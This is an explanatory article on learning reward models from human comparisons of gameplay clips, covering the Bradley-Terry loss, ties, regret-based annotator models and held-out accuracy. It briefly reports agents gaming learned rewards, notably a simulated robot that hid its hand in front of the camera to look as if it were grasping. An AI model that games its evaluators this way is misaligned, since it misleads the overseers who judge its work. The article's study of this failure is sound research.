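# Learning reward models from human preference comparisons over gameplay video

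## What it means to learn a reward from gameplay clips

Preference-based reward learning teaches a computer program a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People watch pairs of short videos and pick the better one in each pair. A neural network learns from their choices to give any such video a numerical score, and the program can then practise until its own behaviour scores well. Researchers developed the method largely on video games and simulated robots. It later became a standard step in training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

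Enduro, a racing game for the Atari 2600, illustrates why someone would learn a reward from gameplay clips. The player steers a car through traffic and tries to pass as many cars as possible. Suppose the goal is instead to keep level with the other cars. The built-in score is unsuitable because it rewards passing them. A hand-written replacement would have to find the other cars in the picture and work out their speed, whereas a person can see within a second or two whether the car is keeping pace. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a program to do this from roughly 1,300 human choices between clips. It stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for much of each run, though changes in the background disrupted its driving.

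The agent is the program that plays the game. At each time step it receives an observation, here the last few frames of the screen, and returns an action, such as steering left. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the game also returns a number at each step, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. The algorithm can't do this without a reward, so when the game doesn't provide one, a separate network called the reward model does. It takes the same frames as input and outputs a number for each step.

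A clip is a short stretch of recorded play. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, it ran for 25 time steps, about 1.7 seconds. The annotator, the person judging the clips, sees two side by side and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. Each judgement is called a comparison, and its recorded outcome is a label. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" removes the pair from the data. The written instructions told annotators to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there, so an agent earned no credit for having more lives left. In the version of Enduro where the agent was meant to keep level with other cars, annotators were told to mark down both passing and being passed, but to treat an empty road as acceptable.

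### The loop

Training starts with an untrained policy that drives the car roughly at random. Software cuts clips from this play and sends them in pairs to an annotator, who chooses between them. The reward model is then trained so that the chosen clips tend to get higher total rewards than the rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model, explained in the next section, turns the difference in totals into a probability of being chosen. The agent trains on the predicted rewards instead of the game's points. As its driving changes, new clips give the annotator situations that the earlier ones did not contain. Early on, a person might compare two cars that both drift off the road, and later a car that stays level with the others and one that creeps ahead. These steps run in parallel, and the software sends pairs to the annotator less often as training goes on.

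A person could not give the reward directly, because deep reinforcement learning needs a number at every step for hundreds or thousands of hours of play. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's short account of the same project, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put the share of behaviour that a human has to review at around 0.1%. In the project's best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. These took a person less than an hour, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience. The reward model scores the rest of the behaviour by generalising from the few clips that people have judged, which saves human time but also causes many of the method's problems.

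### Why compare, and why not give marks

The obvious alternative to comparing clips is to score each one out of ten. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they report this from experience and give no figures. The finding is plausible, because annotators who give scores have to use the same scale for hours, and someone who has so far seen only bad driving has little idea what a ten would look like.

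In a related experiment, a program supplied either comparisons or the true total reward for each clip. On the robot tasks, where rewards vary widely in size, learning from comparisons worked much better. On Atari, neither format won consistently, because the experimenters had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign. For games, the case for comparisons therefore depends on people finding them easier to give, which is open to dispute. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), who built *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for collecting human judgements of agents, suggest that rating one clip can be less demanding than comparing two. They still used comparisons for most of their experiments, partly because crowd workers need little training to give them.

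Leaving ties aside, each comparison carries at most one bit of information, and only about which clip ranks higher. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons do not determine the reward for each step. For example, adding ten points to every frame's reward would not change any comparison between clips of equal length. A learned score therefore has no natural zero or unit.

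Clip length is a compromise between giving annotators enough context and keeping each comparison quick. A single frame of Enduro, for example, does not show whether one car is gaining on another. With very short clips, annotators spent much of their time working out what was happening, while with longer clips the time they needed grew steadily with length. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest length at which this steady growth had begun, and their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question.

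### Hidden scores and simulated annotators

Games suit this research because most of them already have a score. The experimenter hides it from the agent, trains on comparisons alone, and then uses the score to check what the agent learned. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) adds that a program can use the same score to answer the comparisons, which makes experiments much faster. The version of Enduro in which the agent should keep level with other cars has no such score, so a person has to watch the agent and judge whether it is doing what was wanted. Most of the field's quantitative results therefore come from tasks that didn't need the method, because performance is hardest to measure on the tasks that do.

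A program that answers comparisons by a known rule is a simulated annotator. In its perfect form it prefers clip 1 whenever

$$\sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t),$$

where $r$ is the true reward for an observation $o$ and an action $a$. It answers at once, costs nothing and never contradicts itself.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered the perfect annotator unrealistic, but real people are too slow for testing many algorithms. In their benchmark for these methods, *B-Pref*, they therefore gave the simulated annotator human faults, one at a time. One version chooses partly at random, and more so when the clips are close. Another gives extra weight to the end of the clip, a third skips pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, and a fourth calls near-equal clips a tie. The last picks the wrong clip one time in ten. On simulated robots, the two algorithms they tested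 did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly when some were wrong. Practice still varies. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only the perfect annotator, while *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters 16% or 28% of the labels to make them look more human.

People differ from the simulated annotator in more than noise. They do not see the true score and may not be adding anything up. If no car gets passed in either of two clips from ordinary Enduro, the simulated annotator calls a tie, but a person may well prefer the clip in which the player is closing in on a car. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) contrasts judging a clip by the reward collected in it with judging it by its regret, meaning how far the moves fell short of the best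 available play. The experimenters trained some people towards each way of judging. Labels from the regret-trained group led to near-optimal behaviour more often than labels from a control group did. Labels from people trained to add up rewards did comparatively poorly.

Human labels do not always give worse results than simulated ones. Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 crowd workers and collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games, then trained agents on recorded play. The agents trained on crowd labels beat those trained on simulated labels in all five games. The gap was tiny in three of them (191.5 against 189.5 in Enduro, well inside the spread between runs), but in Breakout it was 33.5 against 3.0. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a slightly lower average score with human labels across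 seven robot-control datasets, 75.5 against 78.6, although on one dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. An experiment with a simulated annotator is a fair test of the learning method, but it can overestimate or underestimate how well the method will work with human labels.

### Before 2017

The idea is older than its use on games. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by robot swarms. The desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm, so it is hard to specify a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. An expert may still be able to tell which of two performances is better. In the paper's method, the robot performed a policy and the expert ranked it against earlier ones. An algorithm fitted a score to the rankings, and the robot used that score to screen new policies before performing the next. The score was a weighted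 sum of the shares of time the robot spent in each of many typical combinations of sensor and motor readings. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations to the expert, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly, without a learned score.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a better way of choosing what to show the expert next. The experiments used a program as the expert and covered two small problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. About 15 rankings were enough to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration.

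Both of these methods ask for a judgment of a whole performance. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead asked about pairs of short snippets that began from the same situation, reasoning that an expert can compare these more easily. Most snippets lasted ten or twenty time steps. The researchers assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever snippet looks more like it, so their method inferred a policy and used the task's reward only for evaluation. The expert was again a program, and the tests were four small control problems. On one of these, the hill-climbing car, 50 selected questions were as effective as more than 500 random ones.

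Christiano and colleagues describe their method as the same basic approach as *APRIL*, with a way of asking questions close to that of Wilson and colleagues, but they used it at a larger scale. Their reward model for Atari took screen pixels as input rather than hand-made features, and the two clips no longer had to start from the same situation. Non-experts gave many of the labels, and short clips let people make more comparisons in the same time. They estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, with less than ten times the human effort.

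*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) calls this method the "traditional approach" and still uses its pairs of clips and three usable answers. It also lets people give safety reasons for their choices and includes those reasons in the label. The clips come from a world model, which is a learned imitation of the environment.

### What the score is for, and how to test it

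A learned score can be used to train an agent, or to rank existing agents by their average score on footage of their play. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) ranks agents without fitting a score. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, describes paired clips from two racing agents, and a language model then picks the better agent, with no ties allowed.

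The score can also predict what a particular person will like. Akrour and colleagues discuss earlier systems that used comparisons to find the image rendering a user preferred, or to choose what to recommend. For games, the score might predict which stretch of play a given player will find tense. If all annotators have the same instructions about keeping level with traffic, a dissenting label is probably a mistake, but in a study of taste it may reflect a personal preference that the model should learn. Fitting one reward model to a whole crowd obscures such differences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* suggests that its algorithms probably had difficulty with crowd-sourced labels because the labels mixed several preferences.

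Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training whose outcome the reward model predicts correctly. It directly measures how well the model predicts taste, but it is a much less direct test of whether the model is good for training an agent, because the held-out pairs usually come from the same pool of clips as the training pairs, and an agent leaves that pool as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training on Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies never ended. Leike and colleagues explain that a reward model's output is a guess in situations where it has had no feedback. If the guess is too high, the agent seeks out those situations. Held-out clips from early play in Pong would probably not have revealed the problem.

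A reward model may also rank some clips wrongly and still train a good policy. If it misranks two kinds of crash, for example, it can still train a good driver, since the driver soon stops crashing. Akrour and colleagues wrote in *APRIL* that an accurate score was only a means to a competent policy.

A reward model can predict its annotators' judgments perfectly even when those judgments are wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the annotators judge depth.

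## How comparisons become scores, and how accuracy is measured

A label records which of two clips an annotator preferred, but not why or by how much. To turn labels into scores, a training program needs a formula that calculates the probability of each answer from the two clips' scores. It can then adjust the scores until the formula gives a high probability to the answers annotators chose. Nearly all work on gameplay clips uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

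### From frame rewards to a probability

Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength $s$ and assumed that item 1 beats item 2 with probability $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$. An item three times as strong as its rival should therefore win three comparisons in four. For clips, the strengths have to come from the reward model's output $\hat r(o_t)$ at each time step. Christiano and colleagues add these numbers up over each clip, which gives totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, and use $e^{R}$ as a clip's strength:

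$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o^i_t).$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{R_1}$ produces the second form, the logistic curve, which depends only on the gap between the totals. The probability is 0.5 when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as clip 1's total rises further above clip 2's. The exponential keeps every strength positive even when rewards are negative. It also makes the logarithm of the odds on clip 1 exactly $R_1-R_2$, so one extra point of reward anywhere in a clip multiplies its odds by $e$, or about 2.7. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

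Scoring a clip by a plain sum of its rewards assumes that timing doesn't matter, so a crash in the first frame counts exactly as much as a crash in the last. Several mildly good moments can also outweigh one very good one. Christiano and colleagues did not use discounting, which would give later frames less weight, though they thought it a reasonable alternative.

### The loss, with numbers

Suppose that the 25 frames of one Enduro clip have an average predicted reward of 0.048, and those of another clip 0.008. The totals are 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives the first clip a 0.731 chance of being the annotator's choice. Training compares such predictions with the labels through the cross-entropy loss,

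$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

where $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if the annotator chose clip 1 and $(0,1)$ if the annotator chose clip 2. The loss for one pair is thus the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual answer. It is 0.313 if the annotator chose the first Enduro clip and 1.313 if not. Minimising the total is the same as finding the scores under which the whole set of labels is most probable.

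If the annotator chose clip 1, the gradient of the loss pushes the predicted reward of every frame in that clip up in proportion to $1-P$, here 0.269, and that of every frame in the other clip down by the same amount. The label therefore has little effect if the model already gave that choice a high probability, and a large effect if it gave it a low one. All 25 frames in a clip get the same push, including those that had nothing to do with the choice. The network can learn which frames mattered only because similar frames appear in many other clips, some preferred and some not.

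The plain formula is too trusting of annotators. At a gap of 10 points it implies that a person picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong button now and then however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a 5% rate of wrong ones. The corrected probability is

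$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05.$$

For the two Enduro clips this gives 0.708, so the loss is 0.345 if the annotator chose the first clip and 1.231 if not. The correction changes the loss little for close pairs like this one but a lot for lopsided ones. A label that contradicts a 10-point gap has a loss of 10 under the plain formula and about 3 under the corrected one, and the corrected loss is so flat there that the label has almost no effect on the scores. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* uses the same correction, which assumes a mistake rate at the low end of the 5% to 10% found in its own human labels.

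### Ties and discarded pairs

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, since the probabilities of the two choices already add up to 1. A tie therefore counts as half a vote for each clip and enters the loss as $(\mu_1,\mu_2)=(0.5, 0.5)$. A tie between the two Enduro clips would have a loss of 0.788, the average of 0.345 and 1.231. The loss for a tied pair reaches its minimum of $\ln 2$, or 0.693, when the two totals are equal, so training on ties moves the totals closer together.

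Raw losses are hard to compare between games because ties raise the lowest possible average loss. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, points are rare and most random clips contain none, so a simulated annotator calls many pairs a tie and this minimum is high. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* therefore plots each loss against the minimum. Ties are still useful as long as they are not too common, because a reward model has to learn which differences don't matter as well as which do.

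Deleting the "can't tell" pairs leaves only pairs that people could judge, so a reward model's accuracy on those pairs probably overstates its accuracy on pairs picked at random from the footage. The answer options also affect the data. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces annotators to lean one way. On the eight-point scale, a pair that someone finds equal gets a random label that looks like a real preference.

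### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the learned score. This doesn't matter in a game where every run lasts equally long, because adding a constant to every reward benefits all policies by the same amount. It does matter when the agent can affect how long a run lasts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a maze in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. Adding two points per step leaves every comparison between equally long clips unchanged, but the agent now gains a point per step, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their small grid worlds, learning from summed rewards failed badly until they added a fix for this problem.

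The Atari experiments avoid the problem of the arbitrary zero point by hiding the end of each game from the agent, which experiences one continuous run. Christiano and colleagues gave another reason for hiding it, which is that the timing of an episode's end can reveal the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the arbitrary zero point is part of why hiding episode endings is so common.

The zero point is arbitrary, so both Atari studies shift the learned rewards to an average of zero. They also rescale the rewards to a fixed standard deviation. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* uses 0.05 across the labelled clips and repeats the adjustment every 100,000 agent steps. The experimenters found this value by trial and report that training is very sensitive to it. Rescaling changes the predicted probabilities, so the probabilities have to come from the raw scores.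 For example, if two clips' totals of 1.2 and 0.2 shrink tenfold, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip falls from 0.731 to 0.525.

Comparisons fix the scale of the raw scores indirectly, through the annotator's inconsistency. A one-point gap between two clips means that people choose the higher-scoring clip in 73% of repeated comparisons. With a perfectly consistent annotator, the plain formula sets no scale, because once every pair is in the right order, scaling up all the scores always lowers the loss a little further. In practice, a penalty on large weights or large outputs limits this growth, and the experimenter chooses the penalty's strength.

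The sizes of rewards are harder to recover from comparisons than their order. Comparing a 10-point clip with an 11-point clip produces the same label as comparing a 10-point clip with a 100-point clip. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* notes that the reward model can learn the difference only if the training data happen to include pairs that involve the rewards in between. Each label on these pairs forces some gap between neighbouring rewards, and the gaps add up from 10 to 100. Clips that contain several small rewards also help, since an annotator may prefer one large reward to three small ones but not to twelve. Without such comparisons, the agent can get its priorities wrong. In the submarine game Seaquest, the labels did not convey how much more collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface is worth than continuing to shoot enemies.

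Knox and colleagues prove that preference labels based on reward alone can fail to identify the best action, however many are collected. In their example, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins some amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is better on average, and if it is worth 9, the safe action is. A perfectly consistent annotator who judges by reward alone ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels are the same.

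An inconsistent annotator is more informative than a consistent one. Suppose one point of learned reward corresponds to ten points in the game. The annotator then prefers the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win is worth 11 game points and 71% of the time if it is worth 9, and several hundred repeated comparisons could distinguish the two values. If one point of learned reward instead corresponds to one point in the game, the annotator picks the safe outcome about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11 and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9, and nobody will collect enough labels to tell those rates apart.

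### How much one label can tell

A label that picks one of two clips carries at most one bit of information. Allowing a tie as a third answer raises the limit to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. A label reaches the limit only if all answers were equally likely beforehand. When the reward model can already predict a choice between two clips with 95% confidence, the label carries 0.29 bits on average.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* estimates that human comparisons provide "only a few hundred bits per hour", and elsewhere assumes a rate of 750 labels an hour. The two figures are consistent. Ignoring ties, each label carries at most one bit, so 750 labels carry at most 750 bits. If the annotator answers wrongly 5% of the time, each label conveys at most 0.71 bits about the right answer, and at 10% at most 0.53. This lowers the hourly maximum to between 400 and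 540 bits, and predictable answers would lower it further. The study's largest label schedule, 6,800 labels, would take a person about nine hours and amounts to less than a kilobyte.

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Longer clips give the rater more context, which makes the answer more reliable, but each comparison still yields a single bit of information, spread over more frames.

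### Judging where a clip is heading

All of this assumes that people judge a clip by the reward inside it, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. They think this assumption is wrong, and illustrate why mainly with two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash, although most people would surely choose the other.

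Their alternative, regret, compares a clip with the best possible play. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total future reward that a perfect player would collect from situation $s$. In a game without chance events, a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ has

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big).$$

The bracket is what the clip earned plus what a perfect player could still earn afterwards. The formula for the annotator's choice stays logistic, with the gap in regret in place of the gap in reward:

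$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)}}.$$

In the maze, where each step gives a reward of −1, suppose two clips of two steps each start five steps from the goal, with the agent walking towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and the second has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$, so the regret model gives the first a 98% chance of being preferred. The two models agree when both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the game, because the starting values are then equal and no reward remains after the clips. One- or two-second clips from the middle of a game are very far from that case.

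To see whether the partial return or regret model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van makes deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid and every event has a dollar value. After excluding people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because the volunteers knew the reward, the researchers could put the true values into each formula and compare the predictions without training a reward model. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses mean that the typical probability each method gave to a person's actual answer was roughly 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively.

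The regret model predicts people's preferences better than the partial return model, but neither predicts them well, even when given the true reward. Regret's practical advantage was largest with small training sets, where it led to near-optimal driving more often. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with large training sets, although the researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help partial return. Before they added those pairs, partial return led to worse driving than acting at random.

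Knox and colleagues prove that a training method based on regret always recovers the best policies, given unlimited labels from an annotator who judges by regret. This result covers both the maze with a shifted zero and the gamble. However, the computer has to estimate perfect play for every reward function it considers during training, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder from Atari pixels.

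The usual method may still work even if people judge clips by regret rather than total reward. Regret is the sum, over steps, of how far each action falls short of the best one available. A reward model that sums over frames can therefore fit regret-based labels quite well, but it learns each action's shortfall instead of its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when the two are confused. The learned model need not be a bad guide for an agent, because the best action in any situation has a shortfall of zero and all others are worse, so always taking the top-scoring action is perfect play. It would be a poor estimate of the game's points, though, because its total over a run reflects the mistakes made rather than the points scored.

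The weak spot in the regret model is how much the annotator has to know. Someone watching an unfamiliar game can hardly measure play against the best possible. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a less demanding version. Their annotator adds up the reward in the clip and then guesses how the player on screen would get on afterwards, given how that player seems to play:

$$\text{score of a clip} = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat Q(s_L,a_L).$$

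Here $L$ is the length of the clip in steps, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and $\hat Q$ is the guess, which may be off by a limited amount. The difference between the two clips' scores goes into the logistic curve as before. An annotator of this kind prefers the maze clip that heads for the goal, even without knowing the shortest route. Unlike regret, the formula does not subtract the value of the starting position, so a clip that starts in an excellent position and wastes part of that advantage can score higher than a clip of flawless play from a bad position.

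Under this formula, with a discount factor of 0.99, the guess at the end of a 25-step clip keeps 79% of its full weight, so a clip of Atari length serves mostly as a basis for that guess. Longer clips depend less on the guess, but people can judge fewer of them in the same viewing time. Assmus and colleagues derive a limit on the error that combines both effects. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length rose with the amount of footage the annotator could view.

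This is a plausible reply to Knox and colleagues, but nobody has yet checked the formula against human answers the way regret was checked in the delivery game. The annotators in *SP3O* were programs, and for $\hat Q$ they used the reward that followed in the recording. The existing human evidence supports the general complaint about partial return. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, one group practised judging by partial return in one game and then compared clips from another. Their answers still fitted partial return less closely than the answers of people without that practice fitted regret.

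### Ranking several clips at once

Annotators can also put three or more clips in order. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all the clips, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For $K$ clips with totals $R_{(1)}$ to $R_{(K)}$, from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R_{(j)}}}.$$

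With two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If a third clip with a total of 0 is added to the Enduro pair, the clip with a total of 1.2 ranks first with probability 0.599. The clip with a total of 0.2 then ranks above the last one with probability 0.550, so the whole ranking has probability 0.599 × 0.550 = 0.329.

A simpler approach splits the ranking into pairs and trains on each with the ordinary loss. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.309, which is too low because it treats the pairs as separate judgements. Ranking A above B and B above C already implies that A is above C. The difference grows with the length of the list. Five clips form ten pairs but can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a ranking carries at most 6.9 bits rather than ten.

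It is still much more than one bit per question. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, cite theoretical results that favour the joint formula, but also a study in which splitting rankings into pairs worked better in practice. They suggest that pairs remain the norm for human annotators partly because people struggle to order many items that differ only slightly. Their own rankings came from a vision-language model.

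### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

Once a reward model has scores for two clips, it can predict the annotator's choice by picking the higher total. Over $n$ held-out comparisons, this gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the clip with the higher total is the annotator's choice}\big].$$

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Researchers usually either leave ties out or count each as half right. These two rules can give quite different accuracies for the same reward model, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the rule is stated.

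Accuracy does not reflect confidence. Correct predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same, although the loss is much lower for the second. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports both measures because the loss, unlike accuracy, depends on the logistic curve being the right description of human error.

Both measures depend heavily on which pairs are in the test. In ordinary Enduro, points accumulate continuously with speed, so two nearly identical clips often differ by a single point, and the simulated annotator still labels one as better. The reward model in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* could not separate such pairs, and its loss was more than four times the floor, apparently the worst result among the nine games. Yet its rewards tracked the game's score closely and the agent played well, because the model had learned to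 recognise the events that mattered, such as crashes.

Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37%, but used them to decide how strongly to regularize the network during training. Accuracy on labels used this way tends to be slightly too high, and an unbiased estimate requires a separate set that was not used for training or tuning.

Wrong labels put a ceiling on accuracy. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a reward model that always knows the better clip scores only $1-\varepsilon$. One that is right with probability $q$ has a measured accuracy of

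$$q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon.$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Reversing this calculation recovers the 80%, provided that the errors are random. If annotators share a bias, the reward model can learn it, and matching their biased labels will raise its measured accuracy.

Close pairs further lower the ceiling on accuracy. If people choose the better of the two Enduro clips 73.1% of the time, nobody can correctly predict their choices on that pair more than 73.1% of the time, even with the exact totals. The ceiling may be 70% on a test full of close pairs and near 100% on a test that compares crashes with clean driving.

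Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy, but it isn't the ceiling itself. If two people each make independent errors on 10% of pairs, they agree on only 82% of them, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. A model that was always right would match one person's labels 90% of the time, so a model that scores 85% matches them more often than the second person does but is still below the ceiling. On questions of taste, the ceiling comes from real differences in preference. If 60% of players prefer one clip and 40% the other, a single score for everybody can't match more than 60% of them on that pair, however carefully they answer.

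### Pairs that share a clip

The number of comparisons in a test can be a misleading measure of how much evidence it contains, because the same clip can appear in many pairs. Fifty clips, for example, make 1,225 possible pairs. If a reward model badly overrates one clip, it will tend to be wrong in every pair where that clip should lose. If the clip appears in 20 of 200 test pairs, that one mistake can lower measured accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

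Standard error bars assume that comparisons are independent. For 1,000 independent comparisons and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way. When the same clips appear in several comparisons, the real margin is wider. Resampling whole clips instead of pairs gives a fairer estimate. This involves drawing clips at random with replacement, recomputing the accuracy on the pairs among them, and repeating the process many times to see how much the accuracy varies.

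Clips shared between pairs can also leak from training into the test. If an experimenter shuffles all the pairs and holds out a fifth, most clips in the held-out pairs will also have appeared in training, paired with other clips. A network that has only memorised a score for each training clip will then do well on the test but may fail on new footage. Splitting by clip prevents this. Splitting by whole run is safer still, because neighbouring clips from one run can be almost identical. This problem is worse for comparisons within one episode.

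### Correlation with the true score

If a game has a built-in score, a second test can compare the learned reward with that score without using labels. Evaluators cut new footage into stretches, add up the learned reward and the true score in each, and plot one total against the other. The zero and unit of the learned reward are arbitrary, so agreement is perfect if the points fall on any rising straight line. The correlation coefficient measures how close the points come to such a line, and it doesn't change when the rewards are shifted or multiplied by a positive number. A rank correlation is more lenient because it measures only how similarly the two totals order the stretches.

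Correlation can reveal errors in the size of predicted scores that accuracy misses. A reward model that gives scores of 10, 11 and 12 to clips worth 10, 11 and 100 gets every comparison right, but its scores plotted against the true ones do not lie on a straight line, so their correlation is below 1.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the length of the stretches over which rewards are added up. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* compares the reward model's totals with the game score over 25 and 1,000 steps. In Q\*bert, where the player hops across tiles to change their colour, a reward model trained on human labels failed to distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over 25 steps. Over 1,000 steps, its totals lined up well with the score because small errors averaged out. Longer stretches make the model look more accurate, but they can hide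 rewards that arrive at the wrong moment, which an agent may learn to exploit.

The footage in those plots came from agents that had already trained successfully, so the correlations show how well the reward model tracks the score on competent play, not on whatever a different agent might try. With human labels, a low correlation can also reflect the annotator's preferences rather than an error in the reward model. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and this partly explains why the learned reward differed from the score.

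## How networks score video, and what pretrained vision adds

The Bradley-Terry model takes the reward at each time step as given. A neural network must predict that reward from pixels, after training on a few thousand labels that carry little more than one bit each. The Atari experiments made this feasible by using a very small network and regularizing it during training. Later experiments start from a network already trained on another image or video task.

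### The Atari reward network

Christiano and colleagues designed the network, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reuses it almost unchanged. The network takes a stack of four greyscale frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. The agent acts 15 times a second and the frames come from its last four steps, so the stack covers about a quarter of a second. This is enough to show which way a car or a ball is moving, which a single frame can't show.

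Most games display their score on the screen, so a network could learn to recognise the digits instead of the play. Christiano and colleagues therefore blacked out the score in every game. They also covered the speedometer in Enduro and the count of remaining enemies in the shooting game BeamRider.

Four convolutional layers process the stack. A convolutional layer slides a small window across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values inside the window at each position. One set of weights is called a filter. The layer applies each filter at every position, so a filter that responds to cars does so wherever the car is. Each of the four layers has 16 filters. The last layer's output goes to a layer of 64 units, each connected to every value in that output, and then to a single output, the reward. The sizes and weight counts below assume that the windows stay inside the image.

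| Layer | Window | Pixels between positions | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 × 7 | 3 | 26 × 26 × 16 | 3,152 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 11 × 11 × 16 | 6,416 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 9 × 9 × 16 | 2,320 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 × 16 | 2,320 |
| Fully connected | – | – | 64 | 50,240 |
| Output | – | – | 1 | 65 |

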